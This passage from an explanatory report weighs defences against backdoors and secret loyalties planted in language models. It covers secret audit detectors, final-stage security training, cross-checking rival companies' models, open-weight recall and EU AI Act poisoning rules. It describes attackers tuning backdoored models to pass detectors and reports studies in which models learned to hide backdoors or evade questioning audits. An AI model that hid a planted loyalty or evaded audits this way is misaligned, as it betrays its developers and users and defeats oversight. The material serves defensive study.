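The first reports of Anthropic's misrouted requests were lost among ordinary complaints, which suggests that this is a real problem. Staged release is therefore good for limiting obvious faults but poor at finding rare backdoors. It also delays income from the new model and requires the company to keep the old one running, though the company can then return to the old model quickly if something goes wrong.

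### Keeping audit methods secret

An attacker who knows how a company audits its models can keep adjusting a planted behaviour until it passes. Davidson therefore suggests restricting some details of the audits and data filters to the people who need them. This makes tampering harder without changing how long an audit takes.

Keeping a detector private can make it much more effective. An attacker with a copy of Microsoft's scanner would need about eight attempts to get a backdoored model past it. If the company added a second detector that independently catches half of all backdoors, an attacker with copies of both would still need only about 16 attempts. If the second detector were private, the attacker couldn't practise against it, and it would catch half of the models that got past the first.

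Researchers have shown that attackers who have a detector can train models to evade it, but they haven't measured how much it helps to keep the detector secret or how long that protection lasts. Secrecy probably gives little protection against an executive, who may be able to ask for the details or order a practice audit.

Secrecy also makes the defence harder to improve, because outside researchers can't check an unpublished method for flaws. Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing knowledge of the data filters between teams reduces productivity, could make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. A company could limit these problems by publishing most of its methods and keeping a few tests secret for the final audit.

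### Letting the defender train last

Banerjee points out that an attacker has the best chance at the end of training, when no later training can weaken the planted loyalty. An attacker who acts in the ninth month of a year-long run has to make the loyalty survive three more months of training. The attacker may need to train the model to resist changes and to hide the loyalty from people trying to remove it.

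The defender can take this advantage by reserving the last stage of training for security. Davidson suggests planting ten passwords and then training the model to ignore them all, in the hope that it also learns to ignore the attacker's. If this worked, the defender could repair a model without first finding the tampering, so detection time would matter less. He also suggests training in a master password that overrides all the others. The company would add it to every conversation.

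Experiments on ordinary backdoors have partly tested the first idea. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planting a harmless backdoor and then training it away removed nearly all of the attackers' backdoors. The result may not extend to secret loyalties, because the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* taught some models to hide their backdoors better, and a more capable model might learn to hide a loyalty in the same way.

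The extra training takes computing power and delays the release. It can also make the model worse, as Xu and colleagues found with Qwen. The company has to sign the weights immediately afterwards, or an attacker can still tamper with them after the training. Even then, the advantage may not last long, because developers usually keep training their models after release. Each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper, though it may also erase something planted earlier.

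### Checking one company's model with another's

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several companies and have employees use them to check each other's work. This could shorten the time to detect tampering. It could also shorten the time to contain it, since a customer that already uses a second supplier can switch quickly.

The argument depends on the models not sharing a fault. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is an executive at one company, but less so when the attacker publishes poisoned web pages, since several companies may collect the same pages. Phantom Transfer also worked between different families of models, so a company that trained on a competitor's answers might pick up a planted preference.

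Customers who compare the answers of several models have to pay for the extra models and for people to investigate disagreements. If two models disagreed on 5% of a million tasks for harmless reasons, a backdoor that activated once would be hidden among 50,000 other disagreements. The comparison would work better for a narrow question, such as whether a piece of code contains a security weakness, than for advice on which reasonable people differ.

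The closest experiment to using models from competing companies to detect a secret loyalty is the test of CleanGen, which corrects one model's output with another's. The test used a known kind of backdoor, so it doesn't show how well such models would detect a secret loyalty.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A company that has published a model's weights can delete the official copy but can't control the copies on other people's computers. Some of these computers may never connect to the internet, and their owners may have renamed the model. A licence that requires owners to delete the model doesn't help if the company can't find those owners.

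The time needed to contain the tampering then depends on how quickly each user acts. If 10% of the people still running a backdoored model replaced it every month, 28% of the original users would still be running it after a year. AWS had a smaller version of this problem with the altered Amazon Q extension.

Open release also helps defenders, because anyone can scan the weights. A user who keeps a verified copy is safe if the developer later swaps the weights. Publishing the weights may therefore shorten the time to detect tampering while making complete containment impossible.

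A developer can get some of both benefits by offering the model as a service for several months and inviting outside auditors to examine the weights before publishing them. People who need the weights would have to wait longer, and the auditors might still miss a hidden loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that researchers can already train open models to have loyalties that audits based on questioning fail to detect.

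### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers poisoning directly. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use for recruitment or credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components.

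This covers most of an incident, from prevention to repair, but sets no time limit for any stage. The article also says backup plans can help make a system robust, but it doesn't require a clean checkpoint or a provenance log. An executive who misuses legitimate access may not count as an unauthorised third party, although the separate wording on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker is.

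These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education. Their original date was 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

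General-purpose models, which include most large language models, come under other rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses Article 55, which covers the ones that pose a systemic risk. Obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's language model will therefore have duties under Article 15, but may not have the training data needed to investigate poisoning.

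Official guidance has so far added little on this point. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines the Commission has yet to issue on the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and quality management. These guidelines could specify what records a developer should keep, but the provisions they cover aren't specifically about poisoning. Developers may also have to comply before technical standards are ready. The Commission had proposed linking the start date of the duties to those standards, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.
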